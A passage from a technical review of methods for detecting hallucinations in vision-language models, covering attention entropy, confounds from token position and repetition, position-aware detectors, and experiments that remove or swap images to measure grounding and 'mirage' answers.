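Other results from the researchers suggest that late attention matters. In layers 21 to 28 of LLaVA, attention accounted for 72% of the change in the truth margin, more than the small networks did, and the gap between right and wrong answers was widest at layer 24. This attention may go mostly to text. But Liu's *Seeing but Not Believing* found that models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families often attend to the right evidence while giving a wrong answer, and that deep-layer attention can be used to locate that evidence. This supports the claim that good attention doesn't guarantee a good answer, but it doesn't fit well with the idea of an outdated map.

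### The dog with the collar

One example shows that a model can focus its attention on the right object and still answer incorrectly. PaliGemma was given a photo of a dog in a red collar on a surfboard and asked, "Is the dog wearing a collar?" Its attention formed a single region on the dog, and its entropy of 0.321 was among the lowest 15% in the dataset. By the usual rule, entropy this low should indicate a reliable answer, but the model answered "No".

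In the layer-by-layer word scores, "Yes" rose up to layer 10 and then fell. By layer 14, the wrong answer scored much higher. Mann and colleagues conclude that the model attended to the dog but failed to interpret what was there. They also report that the hidden-state probe correctly flagged the answer as unreliable.

The example is ambiguous because the model may have attended to the dog but not to its collar. If the entropy is in nats, 0.321 is equivalent to an even split over only 1.4 patches, so most of the attention could have been on the dog's back. The model also gave "No" a probability of only 0.546, so output confidence would have flagged this answer without access to hidden states.

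### Weaknesses of the study

The most serious limitation of the attention results is that they average over heads, which can hide the few heads that locate objects. The results are good evidence against using the sharpness of an average heatmap as a sign of reliability, but much weaker evidence about individual heads.

The models are also small (3 to 7 billion parameters) and old (from 2023 and 2024). The researchers note that attention may be more closely tied to correctness in larger models. Using these models limits how far the result generalises, but it can't explain why other studies got different results, because several of the more successful detectors also use LLaVA-1.5-7B.

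It's unclear how many answers the correlations cover, and which ones. The confidence intervals are about as wide as we'd expect from 3,090 independent answers (1.96/√3090 is 0.035), but three models answering every question would produce 9,270. The conference abstract by Mann and colleagues gives a different figure of more than 50,000 samples.

Qwen2-VL's accuracy is also suspiciously low, at 28.8%, compared with 67.6% for the older LLaVA-1.5. Guessing would score higher on yes/no questions. The prompts or the grading may be faulty, in which case many of the labels for Qwen2-VL wouldn't reflect whether it processed the image correctly.

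There are more contradictions in the results on hidden states:

- In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, each model's probe has exactly the same AUROC on LLaVA-Bench as on POPE, to three decimal places. This is almost certainly a copying error. *Where Reliability Lives* gives PaliGemma's probe 0.834 on LLaVA-Bench instead of 0.738. With only 90 questions, a fifth of them for testing, even a correct figure would rest on 18 answers.
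- The researchers describe the successful LLaVA probe as linear and name the last layer as the best place to start. But they also list a linear probe on the last hidden state with an AUROC of just 0.620.
- A figure in *Where Reliability Lives* gives an average accuracy drop of 30.1% for switching off single units in LLaVA's last layer. The text reports a change of at most half a percentage point. Switching off five units together lowered accuracy by two points, which is four questions out of 200.

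These problems make the exact size of the hidden-state advantage doubtful. They affect the attention result less, since both papers report the same correlations and near-chance AUROCs. The code is public, so other researchers can rerun the analysis.

### Why some detectors do better

The detectors with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.89 use different inputs, so their results can be compatible with this one. At least four differences could matter, and some have better evidence than others.

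Training is the best-supported explanation. The study's own attention measures rose from 0.50 to 0.725 when a network could learn from the whole attention map, although that network also had more information. Prabhakaran and colleagues' comparison of trained and untrained attention scores also supports this explanation.

Training may matter more than the choice of attention measure. Acharya and colleagues compared their Gini-coefficient classifier with two that use the eigenvalues of attention-based matrices, which summarise the overall structure of attention. Those two scored 0.63 to 0.89 on the same medical questions, close to the Gini classifier's range. If different features work about equally well, the high scores are only weak evidence that concentration plays a special role.

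The type of answer may matter too. In a caption, every object word is a claim that something is present, but a POPE answer can also be "No". Suppose a model is right on 80% of 1,000 questions, half of them about objects that are present, and its attention is focused whenever the object is there and scattered whenever it isn't:

| Answer | Number | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "Yes" | 400 | focused |
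| Correct "No" | 400 | scattered |
| Wrong "Yes" | 100 | scattered |
| Wrong "No" | 100 | focused |

Half of the right answers and half of the wrong answers have focused attention, so the AUROC for correctness is 0.5. Among the "Yes" answers alone, the AUROC is 1. Attention could therefore be a perfect sign that an object is present and still show no link with correctness in a test like this one.

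This explanation is a conjecture, since Mann and colleagues don't report separate results for "Yes" and "No". But it fits their observation that attention was well focused in about 15% of the LLaVA failures they examined. In their example, the model attended only to a chair but answered "No" when asked whether there was one.

*Beyond the Global Scores* provides a partial test of the difference between tasks, because it ran the same kinds of detectors on LLaVA-1.5's captions and on its POPE answers:

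| Detector | AUROC on captions | AUROC on POPE |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mass | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Raw attention weights (DHCP) | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Word predictions from internal vectors (ProjectAway) | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Separate image-and-text model (HalLoc) | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Dispersion and similarity | 0.88 | 0.75 |

All five detectors did worse on POPE, including two that don't rely on attention, so the task seems harder for detectors in general. The POPE data also contained few errors to learn from. The cancellation between "Yes" and "No" may not be involved here, because the researchers measured dispersion at the word "Yes".

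Attention can sometimes reveal errors in short answers. Acharya and colleagues' detector works on answers to medical questions, and *DHCP* (2024), which trained classifiers on the attention of four vision-language models, reports catching about 85% of the hallucinated answers on POPE itself, with a precision of 60 to 80%. This seems inconsistent with the 0.69 that the same method scored in *Beyond the Global Scores*, but differences in the models and training data could explain the gap. Both results are well above the 0.50 for untrained entropy.

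It's less clear how much averaging over heads matters. The result for selected heads in PaliGemma suggests it hides some information, and Acharya and colleagues found differences in individual heads. But the dispersion score in *Beyond the Global Scores* also averages over heads first and still worked well on captions, so averaging doesn't remove the signal when a trained classifier can combine all the layers. A direct test would, without training, compute entropy both ways for the same answers and compare the AUROCs.

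The last difference is that Mann and colleagues' entropy leaves out the amount of attention, or mass, while Song and colleagues multiply it into their score. Mass can account for most of that detector's success on captions. But adding it might not have made attention a useful signal on the POPE questions, since the mass-based detector did badly there.

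## Token position and other confounding factors

In captions, attention mass separates real objects from hallucinated ones fairly well, but a word's position in the caption does so about equally well without using the image or the model's attention. Attention to the image decreases as a caption gets longer, and hallucinations tend to appear late, so a score based on attention may mostly measure how late a word appears.

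### Simpson's paradox

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose every caption has an early part and a late part, and attention mass depends mainly on which part a word is in:

| | Correct words | Hallucinated words |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mass of early words | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Attention mass of late words | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Share of words that come early | 80% | 20% |
| Average attention mass | 0.26 | 0.16 |

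In both the early and late parts of the caption, hallucinated words get slightly more attention than correct ones. But over the whole caption, correct words average 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26, while hallucinated words average 0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.16. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because most correct words come early, when attention is high, and most hallucinated words come late.

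AUROC has the same problem. If every word has the attention mass in the table, a correct word ranks above a hallucinated one only when the correct word is early and the hallucinated one is late. Attention therefore has an AUROC of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while position alone has an AUROC of 0.80. If we compare only words in the same part of the caption, the AUROC of attention is 0.

In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) found this reversal in a real model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. They had it describe 5,000 MSCOCO photos and used CHAIR to label each object word as correct or hallucinated. For each word, they averaged the attention weights of the 20 most attended image patches over all heads in layers 5 to 18. Correct words had more attention on average across all positions, but at most individual positions, hallucinated words had as much or more.

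The average weight of the top 20 patches equals *M* × *T*₂₀ / 20, where *M* is the attention mass on the image and *T*₂₀ is the share of that mass on those patches. A higher value for hallucinated words can therefore mean that the image gets more attention, that the attention is more concentrated, or both. Zohrabi and colleagues note that attention sinks could contribute.

### First mentions

Repetition is another confounding factor. Zohrabi and colleagues also found that LLaVA attends more to the image when it first mentions an object than when it mentions the object again. Captions often repeat correct objects but usually mention hallucinated ones only once, so at a given position, a hallucinated word is more likely than a correct one to be a first mention.

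This could explain the difference between the late words in the example. Suppose late first mentions have a mass of 0.12 and late repeats have 0.08, whether or not the object is real. If all the hallucinated words but only half of the correct ones are first mentions, the hallucinated words average 0.12 and the correct ones average 0.10.

When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in average attention between correct and hallucinated words largely disappeared. This suggests that average attention is a poor indicator of whether an object is real once position and repetition are held constant. The reversal therefore isn't good evidence that hallucinated objects attract extra attention.

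The effect of position also depends on the layer. For first mentions, attention in the first ten layers fell quickly as the caption grew and was about the same for correct and hallucinated words. In the last ten layers, it stayed fairly stable and was sometimes higher for hallucinated words than for correct ones.

### A detector that separates position from internal signals

Token position is easy to learn from, so a classifier that receives it along with thousands of attention features may largely ignore those features. To avoid this, Zohrabi and colleagues trained two models for their detector, HaloProbe.

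The main classifier, *f*, uses attention and output confidence as well as position and repetition. Its training data are balanced so that correct and hallucinated words are equally common at each position and number of repetitions. Position alone therefore can't help it. The second model, *g*, estimates the probability that a word is correct from position and repetition alone, using the natural mix of words. HaloProbe then combines the two:

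$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{f g}{f g + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

This is Bayes' rule, which here means multiplying odds. Suppose the internal signals give *f* = 0.4, or odds of 2 to 3 that the word is correct. If the word comes early and *g* = 0.9, its position gives odds of 9 to 1. The combined odds are 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86. If the word comes late and *g* = 0.5, the probability stays at 0.4, so with the same internal signals the word is probably wrong.

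HaloProbe had an AUROC of 0.935 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.918 for Shikra and 0.936 for MiniGPT-4. Its accuracy for LLaVA-1.5 was 90.0%, but labeling every word correct would give 84.6%. Its precision of 92.5% and recall of 95.8% are for detecting correct words. Together, these figures imply that HaloProbe caught only about 57% of the hallucinated words and that about 29% of its warnings were false.

To see which inputs mattered, Zohrabi and colleagues replaced some of them with random noise:

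| Inputs that remain | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.935 |
| All except attention | 0.828 |
| Attention and output confidence | 0.921 |
| Position, repetition and first mention | 0.817 |

Removing position, repetition and first mention hardly reduced the AUROC. Position may still matter, because attention falls with position and a classifier can use attention as a proxy for position.

A better test is to balance the test data by position too. This lowered the main classifier's AUROC from 0.923 to 0.877, so most of its ability to detect hallucinations doesn't come from position. Some of it may still come from repetition or output confidence, which the classifier also receives. Balanced training made little difference to the ranking, since a classifier trained on the natural mix had an AUROC of 0.876 on the same balanced test.

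The researchers also built a test in which position is misleading, with hallucinated words from positions 10 to 30 and correct words from positions 110 to 130. HaloProbe's average accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 52.7% for a classifier trained in the usual way and 50% for guessing, so early hallucinations remain difficult to detect even for a method designed to handle them.

### Position as a detector

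If position is such a strong clue, detectors should have to outperform it. Chen and colleagues tested this on captions that six models wrote for 5,000 MSCOCO photos. Their baseline uses only the position of an object's first token in the caption and treats objects that appear later as more likely to be hallucinated. They scored only the first mention of each object, so repeated mentions can't affect the results.

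They compared this baseline with seven detectors that need no trained classifier. Two of these add up attention weights:

- SVAR (summed visual attention ratio) is the attention mass on the image, averaged over heads and added up over a range of layers. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, introduced it after finding that real objects received more attention than hallucinated ones in layers 5 to 18 of LLaVA-1.5.
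- PAS (prelim attention score) adds up the attention to the text that the model has already written. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, interpret a high score as a sign that the model is continuing its own text and ignoring the image.

PAS rises almost automatically with token position. Suppose a head gives equal weight to LLaVA's 576 image tokens, 40 prompt tokens and every token generated so far. The generated text then gets 1.6% of the attention after 10 tokens and 14% after 100, even though the head still weights every token equally. By default, PAS also uses only the first layer, where the query depends on a single token and its position, so it contains no information from the image.

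Hoang-Xuan and colleagues' own results suggest that PAS doesn't specifically measure reliance on earlier text. In LLaVA-1.5-7B's first layer, attention to the text written so far detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.841 for attention to the image, 0.839 for the instruction and 0.831 for the start token. For the last three, lower attention indicated a hallucination. The researchers attribute the similar scores to the requirement that attention weights add up to 1. Token position is a simple explanation for why all four detect hallucinations, since the text takes more attention away from everything else as it grows.

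In Chen and colleagues' comparison, position did nearly as well as both attention scores on average. The last two models in the table are newer versions that they tested separately, so the average doesn't include them:

| Model | AUROC of position | SVAR | PAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.834 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.832 | 0.814 | 0.834 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.885 | 0.887 | 0.891 |
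| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.739 | 0.793 | 0.771 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.788 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.722 | 0.762 | 0.749 |
| Average of these six | 0.797 | 0.813 | 0.812 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.783 | 0.787 | 0.791 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.763 | 0.774 | 0.783 |

For the two LLaVA models, position performs better than SVAR and almost as well as PAS. For Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4, attention outperforms position more clearly, by 0.02 to 0.05. Part of this lead may come from tuning, because the researchers used 500 labelled photos to choose the layers for these models, while position needs no tuning. The lead is 0.02 or less for Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5, so attention isn't consistently more useful than position in newer models.

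The best evidence that attention mass adds information beyond token position comes from a second set of photos, Objects365. For Qwen3-VL, position had an AUROC of only 0.568 on these photos, while SVAR reached 0.715, so position can't account for most of SVAR's performance. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, position was still slightly ahead, at 0.729 against 0.721.

### Removing the earlier text

A score can correlate with position without depending on it. To test for dependence, Chen and colleagues edited captions by LLaVA-1.5-13B and recalculated the scores for objects from the fifth sentence onwards. In one version, they removed all the sentences before the object's sentence, which moves the object earlier but also removes information. In the other, they replaced those sentences with general remarks of roughly the same length about things like composition and lighting. This removes most of the information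 but keeps the object's position nearly the same.

Replacing the sentences with neutral text lowered the SVAR score only 7% as much as removing them did, so position accounted for 93% of the fall. For PAS, it accounted for 98%. Position mattered less for two other detectors, which compare the model's internal vectors for the word with those for the image or prompt. It accounted for about 20% and 67% of the fall in their scores.

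These percentages describe how the scores change when the text changes. They don't mean that 93% of SVAR's ability to detect hallucinations comes from position. If removing the earlier text lowered SVAR by the same amount for every word, SVAR could still rank real objects above hallucinated ones at each position.

A more direct test is whether attention improves a detector that already uses position. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on position alone, which had a PR-AUC of about 0.51. Adding the attention-mass scores SVAR and PAS raised it only to 0.53. Adding the two comparisons of internal vectors raised it to 0.61, and using all seven detectors gave 0.71. For Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4, however, adding SVAR and PAS improved the PR-AUC substantially.

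### Blank images and early hallucinations

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the detectors depend on the photo. They gave the models a blank grey image along with the caption of the original photo and recalculated every score, keeping the original labels. A detector that relies on the photo should do no better than chance, because the blank image doesn't show which objects were real.

Without the photo, SVAR and PAS kept most of their performance for both LLaVA models and InstructBLIP, while detectors based on output probabilities fell to about chance or below. The attention scores therefore detected hallucinations in these three models largely without information from the photo, even though SVAR measures attention to it. Among newer models, both scores got worse without the photo for Qwen3-VL, but only SVAR did for Gemma-4 and only PAS for InternVL2. SVAR was less sensitive to the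 photo in Qwen3.5 than in Qwen3-VL.

The attention scores are still useful for detecting hallucinations that are probably prior-driven, meaning that the model predicts the same object when given a blank image. On these hallucinations, all five detectors based on internal signals, including SVAR and PAS, beat those based on output probabilities by 0.12 to 0.24 in PR-AUC for LLaVA-1.5-13B. They had no consistent advantage on hallucinations that changed with the image. Token position also detected the prior-driven hallucinations well, so SVAR and PAS may succeed on them because such words tend to come late.

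Chen and colleagues suggest that token position predicts reliability so well because models usually describe large, obvious objects first and small ones later. Small objects are harder to recognise, so a late position partly indicates a difficult object.

They tested this by asking the models to describe the smallest and least obvious things first. Hallucinations then came much earlier, and SVAR and PAS fell to nearly chance level for LLaVA-1.5-13B. To keep the comparison fair, they used only objects that appeared in both the usual and reordered captions. Both scores also got worse for the newer models, but by less.

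This problem is practical as well as statistical. If a blind user asks specifically about small obstacles, for example, a detector that relies on position would miss the errors it is meant to catch.

### What this means for attention entropy

These results mainly concern how much attention the image gets, not how that attention is distributed within the image. Renormalised entropy might be less affected by position, because it doesn't change when new text takes attention from all image tokens in the same proportion.

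Position could still affect entropy in other ways. Words late in a description often name small background objects, and attention to those objects may be more scattered even when the words are correct. If so, hallucinated words could have higher entropy partly because of the order in which models describe a scene.

For each head, HaloProbe's position-balanced test uses both the average weight of the 20 most attended patches and the entropy of the attention to them. But Zohrabi and colleagues don't test the entropy separately, so it's unclear how much it contributes to the AUROC of 0.877. A direct test would pair each hallucinated word with a correct one at the same position, use only first mentions, and calculate the AUROC of renormalised entropy from those pairs.

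Without such a test, we can compare token position with the score that Song and colleagues use, which combines segment-level entropy with attention mass. Its AUROC for LLaVA-1.5-7B was 0.766, well below the 0.834 that Chen and colleagues found for position.

However, the two figures come from different photos and scoring rules. Song and colleagues average the scores of all the tokens in an object's name, while Chen and colleagues use only the first token and leave out the word "orange". These details could matter, because results for summed attention mass on LLaVA-1.5-7B vary widely between studies:

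| Study | AUROC of summed attention mass |
|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 0.74 |
| Song and colleagues | 0.749 |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.811 |
| Hoang-Xuan and colleagues | 0.815 |

The range is about 0.07, roughly the same as the gap between 0.766 and 0.834. It may be fairer to compare each score with attention mass in the same study. Song and colleagues' score beats mass by 0.017, and position beats it by 0.023. For the larger LLaVA-1.5, the differences are 0.010 and 0.018, respectively. By this rough comparison, position does at least as well as segment-level entropy combined with mass, without needing attention weights or a segmentation model. Entropy could still improve a detector that already uses position, but finding out requires testing both on the same words.

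### Answer length

Answer length may be another confounding factor. When Chen and colleagues divided each object's position by the length of the caption, the average AUROC over the six models rose from 0.797 to 0.805, and the AUROC for LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 0.834 to 0.847. Knowing how far through the caption a word comes therefore helps slightly, but this can only be calculated once the caption is complete.

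Length matters more directly when researchers average attention over a whole answer before computing entropy. Suppose all the image attention for each word falls on a different patch, and the amount is the same for every word. The entropy is 0 for each word, but the entropy of the averaged map is log 4, or 1.39 nats, for a four-word answer and log 12, or 2.48 nats, for a twelve-word answer. High entropy could then correlate with errors because longer answers contain more of them. Comparing answers of equal length would help rule out this explanation.

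### Concrete and abstract words

Attention may also depend on how concrete a word is. *Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) studies whether models spread their attention more widely for abstract words, such as "justice", than for concrete ones, such as "apple". It compares two text-only Llama models with vision-language models built on them, using people's ratings of how concrete words are.

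Words with more concrete meanings tended to have lower attention entropy, but the relationship was weak. Averaged over layers, the correlation was −0.16 in the smaller vision-language model and −0.10 in the larger one, compared with −0.12 and −0.02 in the text-only models. Even the strongest of these correlations, −0.16, accounts for less than 3% of the variation in entropy.

All the prompts were text only, so this entropy describes attention to other words, not to image tokens. It may also depend on a word's position. If a word can attend to only five tokens, its entropy can't exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats, while with 50 tokens the limit is 3.91 nats. Roy and colleagues' formula doesn't correct for this.

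The way Roy and colleagues assign concreteness ratings could also contribute to the correlation. They give articles, prepositions and similar words a 0 when no human rating exists, so part of the correlation might come from the difference between grammatical words and nouns. They mention word frequency as another possible explanation.

If concreteness has a similar effect on attention to images, it would mostly matter for measures averaged over whole answers, because an answer about the mood of a scene contains more abstract words than one that lists furniture. Studies that use CHAIR compare only names of physical objects, which are all fairly concrete. But those objects differ in size and in how often models hallucinate them. Comparing attention for the same word, such as "fork", in photos with and without a fork would control for both the kind of word and its frequency.

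## Experiments that remove the image

Most of the studies so far compare attention with whether an answer is correct, which doesn't show whether the answer came from the image or from the model's prior. Suppose a model answers 60 questions from the image and gets 54 right, then answers 40 from its prior and gets 28 right. Of its 82 correct answers, 28 came from the prior, and 6 of its 18 wrong answers came from the image. To find out which answers depend on the image, researchers have to change the image and see whether the answer changes.

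### Leaving out, blanking or swapping

The simplest method is to leave the image out, but this changes the input format, and a model may refuse to answer just because the image is missing. A blank image keeps the format but can still ground an answer. For example, "No" is a grounded answer to "Is there a dog?" when the image is a black square. Swapping in another photo gives the model a normal input, but the new photo may show the same thing as the old one.

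Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, define a model's grounding in terms of swaps:

$$G = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid Q,V)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid Q,V')\big)\right]$$

Here *Q* is the question, *V* is its image and *V′* is another image that could have come with the same question. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the model's answer probabilities differ between the two images. *G* is 0 only if the image never affects the answer.

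They also prove that ordinary training may do little to discourage such a model. Compared with the best possible model, the best model that ignores the image has a higher average loss by only

$$I(A;V \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q,V)$$

This is the information that the image adds about the answer *A* once the question is known. Suppose the question is what colour a banana is, and the answer is "yellow" in 95% of photos and "green" in the rest. If the photo always determines the answer, ignoring it loses only 0.20 nats of information. With ten equally common colours, ignoring it would lose 2.30 nats.

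Ordinary training data contain no blank or mismatched images, so the model never learns to decline to answer when it is given one. When Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions paired with the correct images, the share of blank and mismatched images it treated as valid evidence rose from 45% to 96%.

Adding blank images to the training, with "I can't answer" as the target, solved the problem for blank images, but the model still treated 92% of wrong images as valid. A test with only blank images would have made this model look well grounded.

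### Descriptions of images that don't exist

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models 200 questions about images without attaching the images. The questions covered 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, birds and licence plates. They call an answer a "mirage" if it describes the missing image without expressing any doubt. In an ordinary hallucination, the model gives false details about an image it has received.

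The models included versions of GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. On average, they produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Most models produced them 90 to 100% of the time when the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence.

The details were specific but inconsistent. When asked which celestial object the image showed, Gemini-3-Pro described the polar ice cap of Mars, GPT-4.1 the rings of Saturn and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the craters of the Moon. In a separate test, Gemini-3-Pro diagnosed a missing medical image 200 times for each of five image types, and it reported diseases much more often than normal findings. However, the prompt falsely stated that there was one attachment and asked for a "final diagnosis", which may have encouraged the model to name a disease.

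Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and those that models write about real images. They based this on reading examples, so a blind test in which people try to tell the two apart would be stronger evidence. Even so, the examples show that a detailed description, or a chain of reasoning that refers to visual features, doesn't prove that the model used an image.

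### How much accuracy remains without images

The same researchers tested four models on six benchmarks with and without the images. Without the images, each model kept an average of 70 to 80% of its accuracy across the benchmarks. The averages for individual benchmarks, taken across the models, ranged from 60 to 99%.

They also give separate counts for three of the models on three benchmarks: MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MMMU-Pro (college subjects). The table shows accuracy without and with images, followed by the share that remains:

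| Model | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% / 61.5% (71%) | 43.9% / 65.5% (67%) | 47.9% / 76.0% (63%) |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% / 63.5% (71%) | 49.2% / 65.9% (75%) | 49.6% / 68.0% (73%) |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% / 68.8% (47%) | 37.9% / 77.8% (49%) | 44.6% / 81.0% (55%) |

These counts conflict with one of the main claims in *Mirage*, that every model's score without images was larger than its gain from adding them. Adding images raised Gemini-3-Pro's score by 36.7 percentage points on MicroVQA and 39.9 on MedXpertQA-MM, and each gain was larger than its score without images on that benchmark.

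The shares of accuracy that remain without the image also include lucky guesses. MicroVQA questions have up to five options, so guessing gives about 20%. Subtracting this from the scores with and without the image lowers the remaining share from 71% to 57% for GPT-5.1 and from 47% to 25% for Gemini-3-Pro.

These shares also don't measure how many individual answers are prior-driven, because a model may get different questions right with and without the image. Given its scores on MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 could have answered as few as 5% of the questions correctly both with and without the image.

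Asadi and colleagues gave a clearer demonstration by training a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it outperformed all the vision-language models they tested, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because the model could not process images, all its correct answers were prior-driven.

Accuracy also depends on how researchers remove the image. GPT-5.1 was less accurate when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they removed the image without telling it. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without this notice in 23 subjects and worse in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it behaves as if there were an image. But when they gave the notice, they also asked the model to write out its reason, so the change in instructions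 may explain part of the difference.

Ahmed and colleagues measured the gain from images more widely, testing five models on 4,751 questions from ten domains. The gain ranged from 1.2 percentage points on the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM to 77.3 on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents. This is probably because medical questions often include a case history that a model can use without the image, while a model can't work out the total on an invoice it hasn't seen.

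However, the gain from images can differ between studies that use the same benchmark. On MedXpertQA-MM, Ahmed and colleagues found almost no gain, but Asadi and colleagues had earlier found that images added 22 points for GPT-5.1. One likely reason is that Ahmed and colleagues capped most answers at 128 tokens, which cut off long ones, while Asadi and colleagues let the models reason at length. Differences between the models could also contribute.

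### Mirage rates with blank and wrong images

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models on questions paired with the right image, a wrong image from the same domain, a wrong image from another domain, or a black image. They report mirage rates of 57.3 to 75.0% of all inputs. A quarter of the inputs had the right image, so the highest possible rate was 75%. Among inputs without the right image, rates ranged from 76% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 100%, with GPT-5.4 at 97%.

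The rates are probably too high, because the automatic judge only checked whether the response expressed uncertainty. If the question is about a dog and the model replies that the photo shows a bus, the judge could count the reply as a mirage even though it is grounded.

Ahmed and colleagues checked this kind of judge against people, who labelled a sample of 420 responses from several versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For the original model, they estimated these rates on blank and wrong images:

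| Who judged the responses | Mirage rate |
|---|---|
| Automatic judge that receives only the response | 74% |
| Automatic judge that also receives the question and a description of the image | 45% |
| People | 39% |

The judges agreed well with people on blank images, and most of the excess came from wrong images. The rates in *Mirage*, which used no images, may therefore be less inflated.

Prompts also have a large effect. Telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly raised its rate from 45 to 90%. In Miah and colleagues' study, asking Claude Opus 4.8 to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank before answering reduced its rate on unsuitable inputs from 76 to 15%. So a model may be able to recognise that an image is unsuitable and still answer as if it were suitable.

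### Labels for answers given with the image

A mirage shows what a model does when the right image is missing. It doesn't show whether the model ignores the image when it's there. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, try to label answers of this second kind by comparing each with the model's answer to the same question without the image:

- If both answers are the same and their wording is similar (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between word counts), the answer with the image counts as mirage-like.
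- If the model says that it can't answer without the image, the answer with the image counts as not mirage-like.
- If the model answers confidently without the image but its answer or wording changes with it, the case is ambiguous, and the researchers leave it out.

The last rule excludes some of the best evidence of grounding, such as when a model asked the colour of a banana answers "yellow" without the photo and correctly answers "green" with it. Ben-Levi and colleagues exclude these cases because adding any image might trigger a different made-up answer. Swapping in a photo of a banana of another colour could settle this, since a grounded answer should change to match.

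They then trained hidden-state probes to predict these labels, rather than correctness, while the model had the image. To keep the probes from relying on the topic, they rephrased each question four times and looked for cases in which the same image and nearly the same question gave both labels. They trained on these pairs. They also trained a simple classifier on the text of the responses alone, to check how much the wording gives away. The table shows accuracy, with 50% as chance level for the probes:

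| Input to the classifier | Ovis2.5-2B: VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA | Qwen3-VL-32B: VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response text | 62% | 58% | 67% | 59% | 55% | 45% |
| Internal vectors | 75% | 65% | 68% | 72% | 58% | 57% |
| Attention outputs, best location | 75% | 68% | 70% | 81% | 64% | 69% |
| Difference between vectors with and without the image | 97% | 91% | 71% | 96% | 79% | 76% |

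The internal vectors contain some information about the label, but their lead over the text is only one to three points in two cases. With at most 100 test examples at a time, leads this small could be due to chance.

The difference vectors do much better, but this result is partly circular. The label depends on what the model does without the image, and these vectors include its internal state in that condition. The probe could therefore succeed by detecting that the model was refusing to answer.

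The probes received the outputs of the attention heads, not their weights, so the attention result doesn't concern entropy. The reported accuracies are also probably too high, because they are the best test results among many heads and layers.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone, and in the other, it forms an internal representation of an image that doesn't exist. They offer this as a hypothesis, based on differences between benchmarks. If they're right, attention to the text and attention to the image might differ between the two kinds, but they don't test this.

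### Finding the layer where visual evidence enters

Researchers can compare the model's internal states as well as its answers. In *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, Long, Oh and colleagues (2025) run each question with and without the image and take the vector at the last position after every layer. At each layer, they compute the cosine distance between the two vectors, which is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they're at right angles.

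Long and colleagues then divide the questions by whether removing the image changes the model's answer. In the early layers, the distance is about the same for both groups. From a certain layer onwards, it is clearly larger for questions whose answer changes. They call this layer the visual integration point and found one in all 60 combinations of ten models and six datasets. It was around layers 18 to 20 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and about 60% of the way through the network in three sizes of Gemma 3.

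Some separation in the last layers is almost guaranteed, because the final vector determines the next word and so must differ if the answer changes. The layer where the separation begins is more informative, but it depends on a threshold that the researchers chose by hand for their main analysis.

To score a single question, they average the distance from the integration point *l*\* to the last layer *L*:

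$$\mathrm{TVI} = \frac{1}{L-l^*+1}\sum_{l=l^*}^{L} d\left(z^{l}_{\text{image}},\, z^{l}_{\text{no image}}\right)$$

Total visual integration (TVI) can detect an effect of the image even when the answer stays the same, which a label based on the answer can't do. But a large distance doesn't mean that the model used the right part of the image. The distance may also grow because the model is starting to generate a response that the image is missing. Comparing two different photos would help rule this out.

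Long and colleagues tested TVI on VLind-Bench, a benchmark designed to measure reliance on language priors. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TVI's rank correlation with correctness was 0.72 when they computed it over the layers from the integration point onwards, and 0.15 when they used the earlier layers.

They also tested the average attention to the image. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its correlation with correctness was 0.09 on VLind-Bench and −0.04 on ViLP, another benchmark of this kind. In InternVL3-8B, it was 0.50 and 0.07. Because these benchmarks include questions on which the usual answer is wrong, correctness is a better sign of grounding here than on POPE. The results are therefore evidence against attention mass as a general measure of grounding, but they don't measure how concentrated the attention was.

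### When the answer stays the same

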